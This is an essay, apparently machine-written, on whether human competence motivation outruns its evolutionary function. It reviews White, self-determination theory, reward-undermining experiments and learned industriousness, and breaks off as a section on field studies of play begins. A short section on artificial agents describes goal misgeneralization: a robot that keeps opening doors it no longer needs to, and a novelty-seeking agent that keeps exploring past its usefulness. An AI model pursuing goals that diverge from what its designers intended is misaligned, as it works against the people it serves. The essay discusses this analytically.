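# Human mastery motivation as a test case for competence drives that outrun their function

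## Competence motivation and what it means to outrun a function

Competence motivation is the tendency to seek, use and improve abilities because doing so is rewarding in itself. Psychologists have studied it in infants, schoolchildren, rats and monkeys, and since the early 1990s computer scientists have built versions of it into artificial agents.

"Soulslike" video games, a genre named after *Dark Souls* and known for its difficulty, show the tendency in a fairly pure form. A player walks up to an armoured enemy, dies within seconds, then tries again and dies again, sometimes for a whole evening. The player gradually gets a feel for when that one enemy swings its axe, which is of no use anywhere else. Yet players in a 2017 study by Petralito and colleagues reported that they were learning as they failed, and that the learning motivated them. Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026),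 in *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling*, take the case as a sign that people can feel their skills grow while they keep losing.

Natural selection presumably favoured a drive to become capable because capable animals were more likely to survive and reproduce. The question is whether the human drive now outruns that function by persisting, growing or attaching to new objects in ways that no longer help survival or reproduction. The answer also matters for artificial agents, because engineers train some of them with rewards for skill, novelty and control in the hope of producing something useful. If the human drive has outrun its function, that is some reason to look for the same thing in machines, though the strength of that reason depends on how similar the two cases are.

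### White's case against drives

Clark Hull's 1943 drive theory made such behaviour puzzling. According to *A History of Human Motivation Theories*, by Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, Hull traced motivation to four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. A need produces a state of arousal, called a drive, and any act that lowers the arousal becomes a habit. Objects that regularly accompany food or relief can also become rewarding, but they lose this power unless the pairing recurs from time to time. In Hull's theory, an animal rests by default and acts when it lacks something, until the need is met.

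Animals did not always behave as Hull's theory predicted. In 1930 Henry Nissen observed that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze, which is inconsistent with Hull's principles because the crossing hurts and raises arousal. Later, monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles without a food reward. A defender of drive theory could add an exploration drive, or could treat curiosity as a learned drive that gets its force from hunger. But adding a drive for every activity the theory fails to explain accounts for very little. The learned-drive explanation conflicts with Hull's own rule about pairing, under which an infant who spends months handling everything within reach, and gets no milk for it, should lose interest.

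In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) proposed a different kind of motive. Robert White was a personality psychologist who was challenging psychoanalysis as much as laboratory research on rats. Harvard University's *Robert Winthrop White* contrasts his view with the psychoanalytic emphasis on sex and aggression. He used "competence" for an organism's capacity to deal effectively with its surroundings, and "effectance" for the urge to have effects on them and the satisfaction of doing so. Robert Woodworth had anticipated the idea in 1918, when he wrote of the "pleasure of being a cause". He thought that hunger and fear more often interrupt an animal's activity than start it.

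White held that effectance does not depend on a deficit and supplies energy between bodily emergencies, so an animal explores when it is fed and safe rather than when it is starving or frightened. In a 1966 passage that William Bergquist quotes in *I Dreamed I Was Flying*, he argued that a creature that had built up knowledge and skill out of mere curiosity might survive a crisis of hunger, thirst or danger that would kill a less practised one. White therefore took the biological purpose of effectance to be competence, acquired before a crisis requires it, and he was clear that the animal or child knows nothing of this purpose and acts for the fun of it.

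He also discussed when the urge subsides. He wrote in 1963 that a feeling of efficacy does not require success at anything in particular, because an explorer cannot foresee results. It does require some novelty. In the 1959 paper, interest lasts as long as each act produces a slightly different effect, and it fades once the situation offers no new possibilities. In the 1966 passage, the activity is more or less continuous while an animal is awake and not pressed by its drives, and it ends only with fatigue. The two statements are consistent if interest in any one object runs out but interest in new objects does not, as when a bored child drops the rattle and picks up the spoon. Neither statement includes a point at which the animal has become competent enough.

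### The need for competence

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan carried White's idea into self-determination theory, now among the most widely studied theories of human motivation. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (2000), they name three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy (acting from one's own volition) and relatedness (close ties with other people). By a need they mean an innate psychological nutriment that a person must have to grow and stay well. They compare it to a plant's need for water, which is evident because plants thrive with water and wither without it. They identify a psychological need in the same way, by what happens when people get it or go without. In their account, people are active from the start and need no prodding, unlike Hull's animal, which comes to rest once it has what it needs.

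So they identify a need by the harm that deprivation does, and treat the strength of a person's striving as weak evidence of one. They think an unusually strong wish to control a situation is likely to be compensation for earlier frustration, much as an unusually strong craving for food is a sign of hunger. This makes it harder to infer excess from the intensity of a pursuit. Someone who practises ten hours a day may show how the need works after long deprivation, but little about how it works in ordinary life. However, almost any apparent excess can be interpreted this way, so the interpretation needs independent evidence of earlier deprivation before it can explain a particular case.

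There is a further difficulty in the word "competence" itself. Deterding, Guckelsberger and two co-authors went through the main books of self-determination theory and found several different experiences under the one name. A 2024 version of their analysis, which Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, has four facets:

- having effects: noticing that one's action changes something, whether or not one meant it to;
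- using a skill: noticing a chance to exercise an ability, or that one is exercising it;
- performing well: doing an intended task to some standard, perhaps one that takes real skill;
- growing in capacity: noticing that one's skills have become stronger or more numerous, as when a cook gets faster at chopping vegetables or learns to blanch them as well.

The 2026 published version drops skill use and keeps the other three, which can occur without one another. Players enjoy lavish sound and light in a video game even when they have done nothing well. People report high competence even when their success is certain and they learn nothing. Players of Soulslike games improve even while they are failing.

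Questionnaires mostly measure performance. In the three general scales that Deterding and colleagues examined, only one item concerns learning new skills, and nearly all the others concern whether the respondent feels capable or did well. Their small formal model predicts that people seeking satisfaction from performing well should choose the easiest task available, while people seeking it from improvement should choose the hardest task they can still learn, and leave it when their gains shrink below what another task offers. Each version fits part of the evidence. Several recent studies found that people report more competence as tasks get easier, but people who are free to choose often pick hard tasks and stay with them through repeated failure. Deci and Ryan themselves wrote in 1985 that intrinsically motivated people prefer tasks with less than an even chance of success, but in 2017 that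 the best challenges are ones people can usually master. Deterding and colleagues suggest that researchers measured different facets of competence and treated them as one, which is plausible, though they allow that differences between the tasks could also explain the conflict.

Each facet of competence motivation would outrun its function in a different way. A drive for good performance would keep a person at a skill they had mastered long ago, where success is easy. A drive for growth would pull the person away from a useful skill as soon as progress slowed, toward whatever else they could still learn, useful or not. A drive for mere effects would end in something like pressing buttons to see the lights. Evidence that people never tire of improving therefore doesn't show that they never tire of succeeding, and a study that measures "felt competence" may not test either.

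### Whether a "need" explains anything

In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach (2024) object to explaining behavior by appeal to needs, such as saying that people explore because they need competence. They argue that this treats the need as a black box, which is supposed to cause the behavior but whose own mechanism is left unexplained. Their alternative does not include such a need. A person notices a gap in what they know, estimates how rewarding it would be to close it, looks for the information, and feels rewarded on finding it. The new knowledge then raises new questions, and the process repeats. An agent that worked this way would behave as if it had a need for competence, though no part of it would represent one. Murayama and Jach therefore consider the need a useful fiction, like the equator or the average person.

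The journal printed twenty-five commentaries. Kennon Sheldon and Richard Ryan replied that the alternative still assumes the motive, since a person with no wish to know something would neither notice the gap in their knowledge nor care about it. In their view, people use the computations to carry out their motives, and the origin of those motives still has to be explained. Brendan Schuetze and Luke Rutten agreed with Murayama and Jach that nobody will find a "need-for-competence dial" in the brain, but they too objected that the alternative replaced one black box with another, because it did not explain why knowledge should be rewarding.

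The philosopher Andrea Scarantino argued that the need for competence is a genuine cause. If changing people's need for competence changes how much they explore, he argued, then the need causes exploration in the ordinary sense of "cause", whatever mechanisms underlie it. He added that if having lower-level causes stopped something from being a cause itself, then computations would not be causes because neurons underlie them, and neurons would not be causes because particles underlie them. Murayama and Jach replied that experimenters do change behaviour when they intervene, but can rarely show that they did so by changing the need rather than something else.

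Scarantino seems to have the stronger argument about causation in general, but his concession about the need for competence matters more here. He thinks it is too mixed a category, since it is supposed to cover both a student looking over possible degree courses and a rat in a maze. If several mechanisms share the name, they may have had several functions, and then there is no single answer to whether the drive has outrun its function. It is safer to ask about one behaviour at a time and to use "competence motivation" as a name for the tendency, without assuming that a single mechanism produces it. In the loop that Murayama and Jach describe, every answer brings new questions, and no step checks whether the knowledge is useful. Such a mechanism could run indefinitely without malfunctioning.

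### Motive and function

A child who builds a tower of blocks will say that it is fun, while a biologist may say that she is training hand and eye. These explanations are compatible, because the child gives her immediate motive and the biologist proposes a function, the effect on survival and reproduction that led natural selection to favour the trait. Deci and Ryan make this distinction when they write that play is adaptive for children, but that children do not play in order to feel competent. Their adult example is a man who sits down at the piano in the evening and loses himself in the music. He would not enjoy playing if he were forced to or if the piece were too hard for him, so his pleasure depends on autonomy and competence, but he plays for the music rather than to gain either of them.

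A motive can relate to its function in several ways. Biologists call a trait an adaptation if selection favoured it for one of its effects. A by-product exists because it accompanies a trait that was selected. Bones, for example, are white because of the calcium salts that make them hard, but selection did not favour them for their colour. A mismatch occurs when a trait that once served its function no longer does so because the surroundings have changed. The usual example is the taste for sugar, which helped our ancestors find ripe fruit but now draws people to soft drinks.

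All three could apply to the Soulslike player. The game may still train persistence or quick reactions that are useful elsewhere, in which case the drive is still serving its function. Or perhaps selection favoured a general appetite for learnable challenges, which extends to useless ones because no simple mechanism could tell them apart in advance. Or the appetite may have been well adjusted to a world in which learnable challenges were scarce and mostly practical, whereas an industry now produces them in quantity.

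Dubourg, Chambon and Baumard (2025), in *Human motivation is organized hierarchically, from proximal (means) to ultimate (ends)*, expect evolutionary theory to explain actions that, on their own, look unconnected to any adaptive goal. They describe motivation as a hierarchy, with the means people pursue at the bottom and evolved ends at the top. This is reasonable but needs careful use, because with enough levels in between, one can connect any pastime to survival. In their reply, Murayama and Jach doubt that there is an overarching system at the top. They think selection could have directly shaped particular behaviours and the processes behind them.

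A drive to learn has not necessarily outrun its function just because some of what an animal learns is never useful. By White's reasoning, the benefit of learning comes later, in an emergency that nobody can foresee. Even an ideal drive would therefore have to reward something available now, such as novelty or improvement, that leads to useful abilities often enough. It would also have to encourage many different skills, because a young animal cannot know which ones it will need. An animal with this drive would spend hours on things that never proved useful, which is what observers see in kittens and children. The drive resembles fire insurance, which is not a mistake to buy even if the household never has a fire.

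### Four tests

A drive outruns its function when it continues, grows or changes its target in ways that no longer serve that function. Four tests help to decide whether a given behaviour does so:

1. Payoff: does it continue without any outside payoff?
2. Sufficiency: does it continue after the skill is sufficient?
3. Cost: does it continue at a net cost?
4. Changed surroundings: does it continue after the surroundings have changed so that the skill no longer serves its function?

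The payoff test is the weakest because both the ideal drive and a runaway one would pass it. It is still a necessary first step, because it separates competence motivation from practice for wages, praise or food. Most classic experiments on curiosity and puzzle-solving use only this test.

Continuing past sufficiency is better evidence, but only if we can define sufficiency. A hunter who hits the target nine times in ten may still gain from hitting ten in ten in a bad winter, and where people compete, what counts as sufficient depends on what their rivals can do. Skills also decay without use. But White gives a prediction to test against, that interest should fade when a situation has nothing new left in it. Deci and Ryan similarly observed in 1985 that people soon get bored with merely repeating a skill they have acquired. The simplest version of the theory therefore has trouble explaining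 a person who goes on for years with something thoroughly mastered, or who refines it by margins too small to matter to anyone. Someone who masters a skill and moves on to the next does not pose this problem, at least until the whole series of skills has stopped being useful.

The harm a drive does is a strong test of whether it has outrun its function, provided that one counts the right harms over the right period. Lost money and sleep are easy to measure, but a biological function concerns survival and reproduction, and how much these losses affect either is uncertain. Someone who ruined a knee pursuing mastery may also have gained a reputation that led to marriage. Individual disasters prove little, since a drive that is beneficial on average will still harm some people. Stronger evidence would be that most people who follow the drive lose more than they gain over a lifetime, and continue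 when they could stop.

The test of changed surroundings is the strongest of the four. When improvement and usefulness coincide, nobody can tell which of them holds the learner's interest, so the test removes the usefulness and leaves the chance to improve. If the behaviour stops once the learner has had time to notice the change, the drive was tracking its function, at least roughly. If the behaviour continues undiminished, the drive responds to its own cue rather than to usefulness. The test is hard to run on humans, because the surroundings in which the drive evolved are gone and no one measured how useful practice was in them. It is easier with an artificial agent, because an experimenter can change the agent's surroundings.

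### The same distinctions for artificial agents

In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives as it acts. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The designer usually rewards success at an outside task, such as reaching an exit. An intrinsic reward is instead computed from the agent's own learning, control or novelty. Lintunen and colleagues match several such rewards to the facets of competence. One of them, close to White's effectance, rewards the agent for changing the parts of its surroundings it can influence, and gives less reward each time the same situation recurs. Another common intrinsic reward is learning progress, the rate at which performance or prediction is improving, which leads an agent toward goals that are neither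 hopeless nor already mastered.

The reward an agent receives in training is distinct from the goals it pursues afterwards. An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it helps to reach something else, and a terminal goal for its own sake. Some writers call terminal goals "intrinsic", which can be confusing because an agent trained with an intrinsic reward need not have competence as a terminal goal, and an agent trained only on an outside task might come to have it. In goal misgeneralization, a trained agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training reward was for. An example would be a robot that was rewarded for reaching its charger in a building where the charger always stood behind a closed door, and that now goes off and opens doors, as skilfully as ever, when the charger is in plain view.

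The function of a designed reward is the result its designer wanted, and a robot can fail to produce that result in two ways. The door-opening robot had a sound reward but learned the wrong goal from it. A robot rewarded for novelty that keeps wandering the building long after its designer has any use for a map has learned exactly what it was rewarded for, but the designer chose the wrong reward. The two robots might look much the same to an observer.

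## Laboratory experiments on skill-seeking without reward

In the usual laboratory version of the payoff test, an experimenter takes away food, money and praise and watches whether an animal or a person works at a skill anyway. A few experiments also test when the work stops, or what happens after a reward for it ends.

### Monkeys with locks, cats with free food

Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer ran the best-known early test in 1950, with eight rhesus monkeys and a small mechanical puzzle. A pin held a hook in place and the hook held a hasp, so a monkey had to undo the parts in order. For twelve days, four of the monkeys had the assembled puzzle in their cages, and the experimenters reassembled it whenever a monkey took it apart. The other four had the same puzzle already undone. None of the monkeys was short of food, and opening the puzzle brought no reward. At the end, the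 first four could take it apart efficiently and the others mostly could not. The experimenters then added food to the puzzle, and the monkeys that had learned to solve it did worse. In *Beyond Reinforcement*, Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico cite this disruption, and a similar one that Gately reported the same year, as early signs that an outside reward can interfere with an activity an animal already does for its own sake.

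In another 1950 experiment, Harlow gave two monkeys a six-part puzzle repeatedly for about ten hours. They responded less as the day went on but were still working on it near the end. That is a long time for an animal to spend on a useless task, although a monkey in a bare laboratory cage has little else to do. It is also unclear which facet of competence motivated them. In 1953, Robert Butler showed that monkeys would learn a colour discrimination just to open a window and look out, so Harlow's monkeys may have wanted something to happen and cared little about getting better at the puzzle.

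Experiments with free food give a cleaner comparison, because the animal can get the same food with or without work. In 1963, Glen Jensen trained 200 rats to press a bar for pellets, then put a dish of the same pellets in the cage. Most of the rats kept pressing for part of their food, and those that had made more rewarded presses in training pressed more. Researchers have since seen this behaviour, called contrafreeloading, in many species. Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus argued in a 1997 review that it is useful, even though it looks like work for its own sake, because an animal that keeps sampling a second source of food will know what that source yields if the first one fails. Their explanation fits the finding that hungry animals do it less, since they can spare less effort for gathering information.

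Cats mostly don't work for food when they can get it free. Koffer and Coulson found in 1971 that their six cats preferred the free food, and in 2022 Delgado, Han and Bain found much the same in seventeen pet cats, which ate more from an open tray than from a food puzzle. Rothkoff and colleagues found in 2024 that pet dogs were willing to work for food but did not prefer to. These differences between species are evidence against the idea that an animal clever enough to learn a skill will automatically want to use it. Selection seems to have given some species a taste for this kind of work and others little or none, as one would expect if the trait's function depends on how the animal lives.

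### Deci's puzzles

Edward Deci reported his first experiments on people in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). Twenty-four students came to three sessions and built figures from a Soma puzzle, a set of three-dimensional pieces that fit together in many ways. Halfway through each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The students could read magazines, go on with the puzzle or do nothing, and someone secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzle. Deci used that time to measure intrinsic motivation. Psychologists call this the free-choice measure, and most later experiments use it.

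In the second session, Deci offered half of the students a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he told them the money had run out. The paid students then lost interest relative to the unpaid ones and spent less time on the puzzle than they had at the start, though with so few people the result was only marginally significant. Behaviourists had expected the time to rise with payment and return to its original level when payment stopped.

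Deci ran a second experiment at a student newspaper with two teams of four headline writers. After four ordinary weeks, he paid one team fifty cents a headline for three weeks and then stopped. The unpaid team kept getting faster at writing headlines, while the team that had been paid hardly improved and tended to miss more shifts. Deci checked again five weeks later, in the following term, one of the longer follow-ups in the early work. However, speed is a doubtful measure of interest, and with only one team in each condition, a quarrel or a dull run of news could have caused the difference.

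The third experiment repeated the first with praise in place of money. Students told that they had done very well, or that they were getting on well with a hard puzzle, stayed interested over the three sessions. Students who got no praise became less interested. This decline has had less attention than the effect of praise, but it bears on whether the drive has a limit. Three sessions with the same blocks, without payment or pressure, were enough to make them less attractive, as White's theory predicts for an object that has little new left in it.

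Ryan, who founded self-determination theory with Deci, and his colleagues acknowledge that the samples in Deci's earlier experiments were too small and that some of the effects appeared only in subgroups. They think the paper would very likely not be published today. In follow-up studies published in 1972, Deci used a simpler design, with one session and a free-choice period at the end. He again found that students who had been paid for solving puzzles played with them less afterwards, while students who had been paid just for turning up did not.

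### What a certificate did to drawing

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published the most famous version in 1973, using 51 nursery school children and a set of felt-tip pens. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* describes how they selected these children, picking roughly the half who had shown the most interest in drawing when the materials first appeared. Some agreed to draw to win a "Good Player" certificate, others received the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and a third group drew and received nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were put out again in the classroom during free play. The children who had drawn for the certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who had received nothing and 18 per cent for those who had received it as a surprise.

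The surprise group shows that the certificate itself did no harm, since those children received the same one. The first group differed because they had drawn in order to get it. Deci and Ryan built their explanation, cognitive evaluation theory, on this contrast. They argue that a reward can affect interest in two ways. It can show people that they did well, which supports competence and raises interest. It can also make them feel that someone else is directing what they do, which lowers their sense of autonomy and their interest. The net effect depends on which influence is stronger. Payment for merely doing a task gives people no information about their ability, so it should reduce interest. Payment for reaching a high standard has both effects, and praise should mostly raise interest unless the person giving it is trying to control the recipient.

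In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan combined 128 experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. They set out the results again for teachers in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001). In *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, Lehtivuori (2023) pooled 142 randomised laboratory experiments. The table gives the results of both meta-analyses for free-choice behaviour as values of Cohen's *d*, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations. A value of −0.4 means that the average rewarded person shows less interest than about two thirds of the unrewarded.

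| Type of reward | Deci and colleagues | Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards together | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Tangible rewards (money, prizes, certificates) | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| Expected, for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Expected, for finishing the task | −0.44 | −0.48 |
| Expected, for performing to a standard | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Unexpected | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |
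| Not tied to the task | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Positive feedback | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The two columns agree closely, partly because the two analyses share many experiments and Lehtivuori followed Deci's procedure step by step. Lehtivuori used only published articles, so any failed experiments that went unpublished are missing.

Some of the narrower results are more informative about the mechanism than the averages. In the eleven experiments that included both interesting and dull tasks, Deci and colleagues found a large drop in free-choice behaviour for the interesting tasks (−0.68) and no significant change for the dull ones, where there was little interest to lose. In five studies that compared two ways of praising people, praise given as information raised interest (0.66), while praise given as pressure lowered it (−0.44). The largest drop (−0.88) came from six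 comparisons in which people were paid by performance and at least some got less than the full amount, which is how such schemes usually work outside a laboratory.

### The dispute with Cameron and Pierce

By contrast, Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled about a hundred studies in 1994 and concluded that, overall, rewards do not decrease intrinsic motivation and that teachers had no reason to avoid them. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), they answered critics that protests did not alter the results. They allowed for one negative effect, under conditions they described as highly restricted and easy to avoid. Eisenberger and Cameron took the same position in *Detrimental Effects of Reward: Reality or Myth?* (1996).

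Deci and colleagues had four main complaints about the 1994 analysis:

- it mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, although nobody had claimed that rewards spoil dull tasks;
- some of its measurements came from periods when the reward was still on offer;
- some of the comparisons used the wrong control groups;
- it threw out about a fifth of the effects as outliers, where their own analysis dropped about 4 per cent.

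The first two would each hide any undermining effect. Cameron replied in 2001 with another meta-analysis. In *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) said this analysis appeared to repeat the earlier mistakes.

I think most readers of the two analyses would agree that the laboratory evidence favors Deci's side, because the question was always about interesting tasks after the reward is removed.

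The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that praise tends to help and that some rewards do harm, but they disagree about how often people meet the harmful kind. A newer dispute is about timing. Woolley and colleagues reported that an extra reward raises interest if it comes immediately, and *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* sets out both sides of that dispute.

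The effect is also much weaker in people's self-reports than in their behavior. Across all rewards, Deci and colleagues found no significant change in how interesting people said the task was. The effect is even harder to see at work. Lehtivuori pooled 42 samples of employees and found almost no correlation between performance pay and intrinsic motivation (0.05), and a weak negative correlation (−0.10) where employees felt the pay was a means of control.

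The undermining effect is awkward for the idea that competence motivation has outrun its function. Such a drive ought to be hard to stop, but a certificate with a ribbon roughly halved the time that keen four-year-olds spent drawing. The effect also isn't limited to skill. In an experiment that Ryan and colleagues describe, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) gave toddlers of about twenty months a toy each time they helped an adult pick something up. These toddlers later helped less than others who had received thanks or no response. The experiments are therefore better evidence about autonomy than about competence, since they suggest that people want a challenge more when it seems to be their own idea.

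Kou Murayama, who doubts that a "need for competence" explains anything, led a 2010 brain-imaging study in which participants in Japan tried to stop a virtual stopwatch at the right moment, a task they enjoyed. A scanner recorded activity in the striatum and midbrain, areas that respond to reward. Success raised activity there even in people who were not playing for money. Those who had played for money in the first session showed less of this activity in the second, when no money was offered, and they also chose to play less in their free time. Succeeding at a useless game therefore seems to be rewarding in itself, and payment can reduce that reward for a while.

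### Does the drive have a stopping rule?

Hunger stops when the stomach is full. If competence motivation works the same way, people who have just felt very competent should want less competence, and people who have just failed should want more.

Some evidence fits the second half of that prediction. Kennon Sheldon and Alexander Gunz reported in 2009 that people who felt short of competence expressed a stronger wish to experience it, and that the same held for close relationships. But someone who says they want to feel more capable may not practise anything. In 2011, Rémi Radel and colleagues found that people whose autonomy they had thwarted became quicker to notice words related to autonomy, as a hungry person notices food. In 2013 they found that recovery depended on how competent the person felt, so someone who has lost both autonomy and a sense of competence may give up.

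Fang, He, Fu and Meng (2017) reported a U-shaped relation between frustration from failing at one activity and motivation for a second. Motivation was lowest after moderate frustration and higher when frustration was either mild or severe. They attribute the rise after severe frustration to people's eagerness to prove themselves elsewhere. If they are right, failure partly redirects the drive to another activity, which would be hard to detect in an experiment that offers only one task.

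The evidence fits the first half of the prediction, that satisfying the need for competence should reduce the drive to seek it, less well. Positive feedback is about as direct a way to satisfy that need as an experimenter has, yet in both meta-analyses it *raised* the time people then spent on the task. One possible explanation is that praise signals that competence is available in the task, so people return to it, much as an animal returns to a good patch of berries before it is full. The free-choice period is too short to show what people would do once they had had enough. No one has yet found an amount of success after which people stop wanting more.

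In 2021, Alexandr Ten and colleagues studied the stopping rule by asking what people choose to practise. Nearly 400 adults played an online game in which they learned to predict what families of cartoon monsters liked to eat. One family followed a very simple rule, two followed harder ones and the fourth had no rule, so nobody could learn it. After a short introduction to each family, players were free to choose among them for 250 trials. Ten and colleagues then compared statistical models that predicted these choices from a player's recent success rate, their learning progress (how fast that rate was changing) or both. The models that included learning progress fitted best, and players also used their success rate to avoid tasks that were too easy.

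Players who follow learning progress leave a task when their score stops improving. They leave the simple family once they have mastered it, and they may leave the random one because they never improve at it. But this rule only moves them to another task. The experiment could not have shown whether people ever feel they have learned enough in general, because the number of trials was fixed and the players could not stop to do something else. White's prediction that interest in an object fades as its novelty runs out therefore has fair support, from Deci's unpraised students to the monster game. These experiments provide almost no evidence on whether the wider appetite for learning ever fades.

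### Teaching people to like effort

Kukkonen et al. (2025) call the aversiveness of mental effort one of the more robust findings in the field, and people who can choose between an easy and a demanding version of a task usually take the easy one. Yet people also seek out challenges such as crosswords and Soulslike games, possibly because they learn to value effort from its results.

Eisenberger (1992) proposed in *Learned industriousness* that if reward regularly follows the recognisable sensation of hard work, the sensation itself becomes a secondary reward, as the click of a feeder does for a rat, and so effort becomes less unpleasant. Since effort feels similar across many activities, the change should carry over from one to another. The early evidence came from rats and children. They worked harder and persisted longer at a task if they had previously been rewarded for a hard task rather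 than an easy one, as Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) recount in *The pleasure of effort*.

In *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, Clay, Mlynski and colleagues tested the idea on adults in 2022. The 121 participants in their laboratory experiment watched a stream of letters and pressed a key when the current letter matched the one shown one, two or three steps earlier. The three-step version is hard. Participants won between 1 and 60 cents after each of fifteen blocks. In the experimental group, harder blocks paid more, and within each level of difficulty the payment rose with effort, which the researchers estimated from how forcefully the heart contracted. In the control group, a computer picked the amounts at random. Accuracy had little effect on payment in either group.

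The participants then did fifty addition problems, knowing that they would not be paid or told how they had done. They could set the difficulty from 1 to 5. Those who had earlier earned money for effort chose an average level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 in the control group. The difference was significant after adjusting for how good participants thought they were at mathematics (*p* = 0.029), but just missed significance without that adjustment (*p* = 0.055).

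In five subsequent online experiments with 1,457 people, payment depended only on difficulty. Two experiments gave a significant result, one a marginal result and two no significant result. The pooled effect size was 0.22, which means that the average person in the rewarded group chose harder problems than about 59 per cent of the control group. This effect is small, though the training lasted only about 15 minutes.

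The cause of the difference between the groups is uncertain for two reasons. First, participants rewarded for effort may have learned that hard tasks pay, and carried the habit over for a while without valuing effort itself. Clay and colleagues accept that they can't fully exclude this. Second, the control group's payments had no connection to how hard they worked, so they may have learned that effort is pointless. In that case, part of the gap comes from the controls losing interest in effort rather than the others gaining it. A third group that did the letter task without payment would have helped to show how much each group changed.

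An unpaid control group would help to reconcile Clay and colleagues' result with Deci's. Both experiments pay people, stop paying and look at what they do next, but their results seem to conflict. Clay and colleagues explain that payment can reduce interest in the paid task while raising the value of effort in general, which is why they switched from letters to sums. That is possible, but both of their groups received money, so any loss of interest from being paid would have affected both and would not show up in the comparison.

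### Replications, and how long the effects last

Later work has been less encouraging. Lin and colleagues (2024) rewarded adults for effort and then tested them, without reward, on the same kind of task and on an unrelated one. *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"* (Brooker and Lo Iacono, 2025) reports that Lin and colleagues found limited evidence that the preference for harder work outlasted the reward, and mixed evidence that it carried over to the unrelated task. Brooker and Lo Iacono re-ran the analysis and got the same results, even when they changed its statistical assumptions. This rules out an error in the calculations, but it is not a new experiment.

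Results in pigeons have also been discouraging. The related "work ethic" effect is that an animal comes to prefer a signal it had to work harder for. Vasconcelos et al. (2009), in *Extensive training is insufficient to produce the work-ethic effect in pigeons*, gave their birds sixty extra training sessions in case earlier experiments had failed from too little practice, but the pigeons still showed no preference. In people, any learned taste for effort may be narrower than Eisenberger supposed. Wolff, Stähler and colleagues found that pupils who valued mental effort were less bored in mathematics and pupils who valued physical effort were less bored in sport, and concluded that people value specific kinds of effort.

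It is also uncertain whether people who choose effort after such training enjoy it. They might choose it because it has come to feel like a sign of something good to come, as a gambler may keep pulling a lever without much pleasure. Kraus and colleagues measured the small facial muscle movements that go with pleasure in 194 people, and report that mental challenges set them off. If some people already find challenge pleasant before any training, reward may only strengthen an existing taste.

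The longest-lasting effect in this literature is the loss of interest that payment causes. Deci and colleagues grouped the studies of children by when experimenters measured interest. The effect lay between −0.40 and −0.53 whether the measurement came at once, a few days later or after at least a week, and if anything it was strongest in the last group. By comparison, Clay and colleagues followed their participants for about twenty minutes. Over that time, the gap between the groups held steady in the laboratory and grew somewhat wider online.

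### Allport's sailor

In 1937, the Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives become independent of whatever first gave rise to them, which he called functional autonomy. A man who went to sea to earn a living may long for it years later, when he has money and a house inland. A craftsman who learned to work carefully because his wages depended on it may be unable to do a sloppy job even when they no longer do. Allport thought it a mistake to look for a hidden reward behind such behaviour, because the original motive explains how the new one arose but no longer sustains it.

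If Allport is right, competence motivation could outrun its function when a person learns a skill as a means to an end and keeps improving it after the original reason disappears. Eisenberger's conditioning might explain how this happens, but the two accounts differ on what should happen later. Under Hull's rule about pairing, a secondary reward normally fades when the primary one stops. If conditioning explains the sailor's longing, the longing should weaken with each year ashore unless something renews it, whereas on Allport's account it need not weaken. Neither twenty minutes of unpaid sums nor a week of them is long enough to distinguish the two accounts.

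A third possibility is that skilled work brings its own rewards, such as a clean joint or a boat that goes where one points it, and that these continue after the wages stop. This would help explain both the sailor and the craftsman. The craftsman's motive would then not depend on his pay, but it would still depend on the feeling of doing the job well. If something took away that feeling, such as a machine that cuts perfect joints, he might lose interest within a month.

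### What short tasks can't show about function

The free-choice period in Deci's experiment lasted eight minutes, whereas a biological function concerns a whole lifetime. The sufficiency test also requires people who have become good enough at something, and nobody masters the Soma puzzle in three sessions. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that nearly all the studies in the two large meta-analyses used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing. People get bored with these tasks before they get very good at them, so a decline in interest could mean either that they have had enough of the skill or that the task is dull.

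Testing the drive in changed surroundings requires a skill that was once useful and no longer is. Soma puzzles and cartoon monsters never had a use. As a rough substitute, experimenters can pay people for a skill for a while and then stop. The results are mixed. People drop the task they used to be paid for, but in some experiments they keep choosing hard ones. Participants can see and count money, though, while the usefulness that shaped the human drive was mostly invisible to the people it benefited, who practised throwing stones for fun and fed their families better ten years later. We may therefore learn little from how people react when payment stops about what happens to that older drive when throwing stones no longer feeds anyone.

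Above all, participants in these experiments gave up almost nothing by continuing. They had already agreed to spend the hour, and the room offered nothing better to do. A student who does one more puzzle misses part of a magazine, whereas a young animal that plays in the open for the same eight minutes uses energy it may need and risks falling or attracting a predator. The participants were also mostly young people at universities, a fairly narrow group.

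## Field and developmental studies of play

Wild animals use energy in play that they could use to grow, and predators catch some of them while they play. Field researchers can therefore study what animals lose by seeking skill, which experiments with puzzles and drawing barely examined. They can also track play as an animal grows up and has less to learn.

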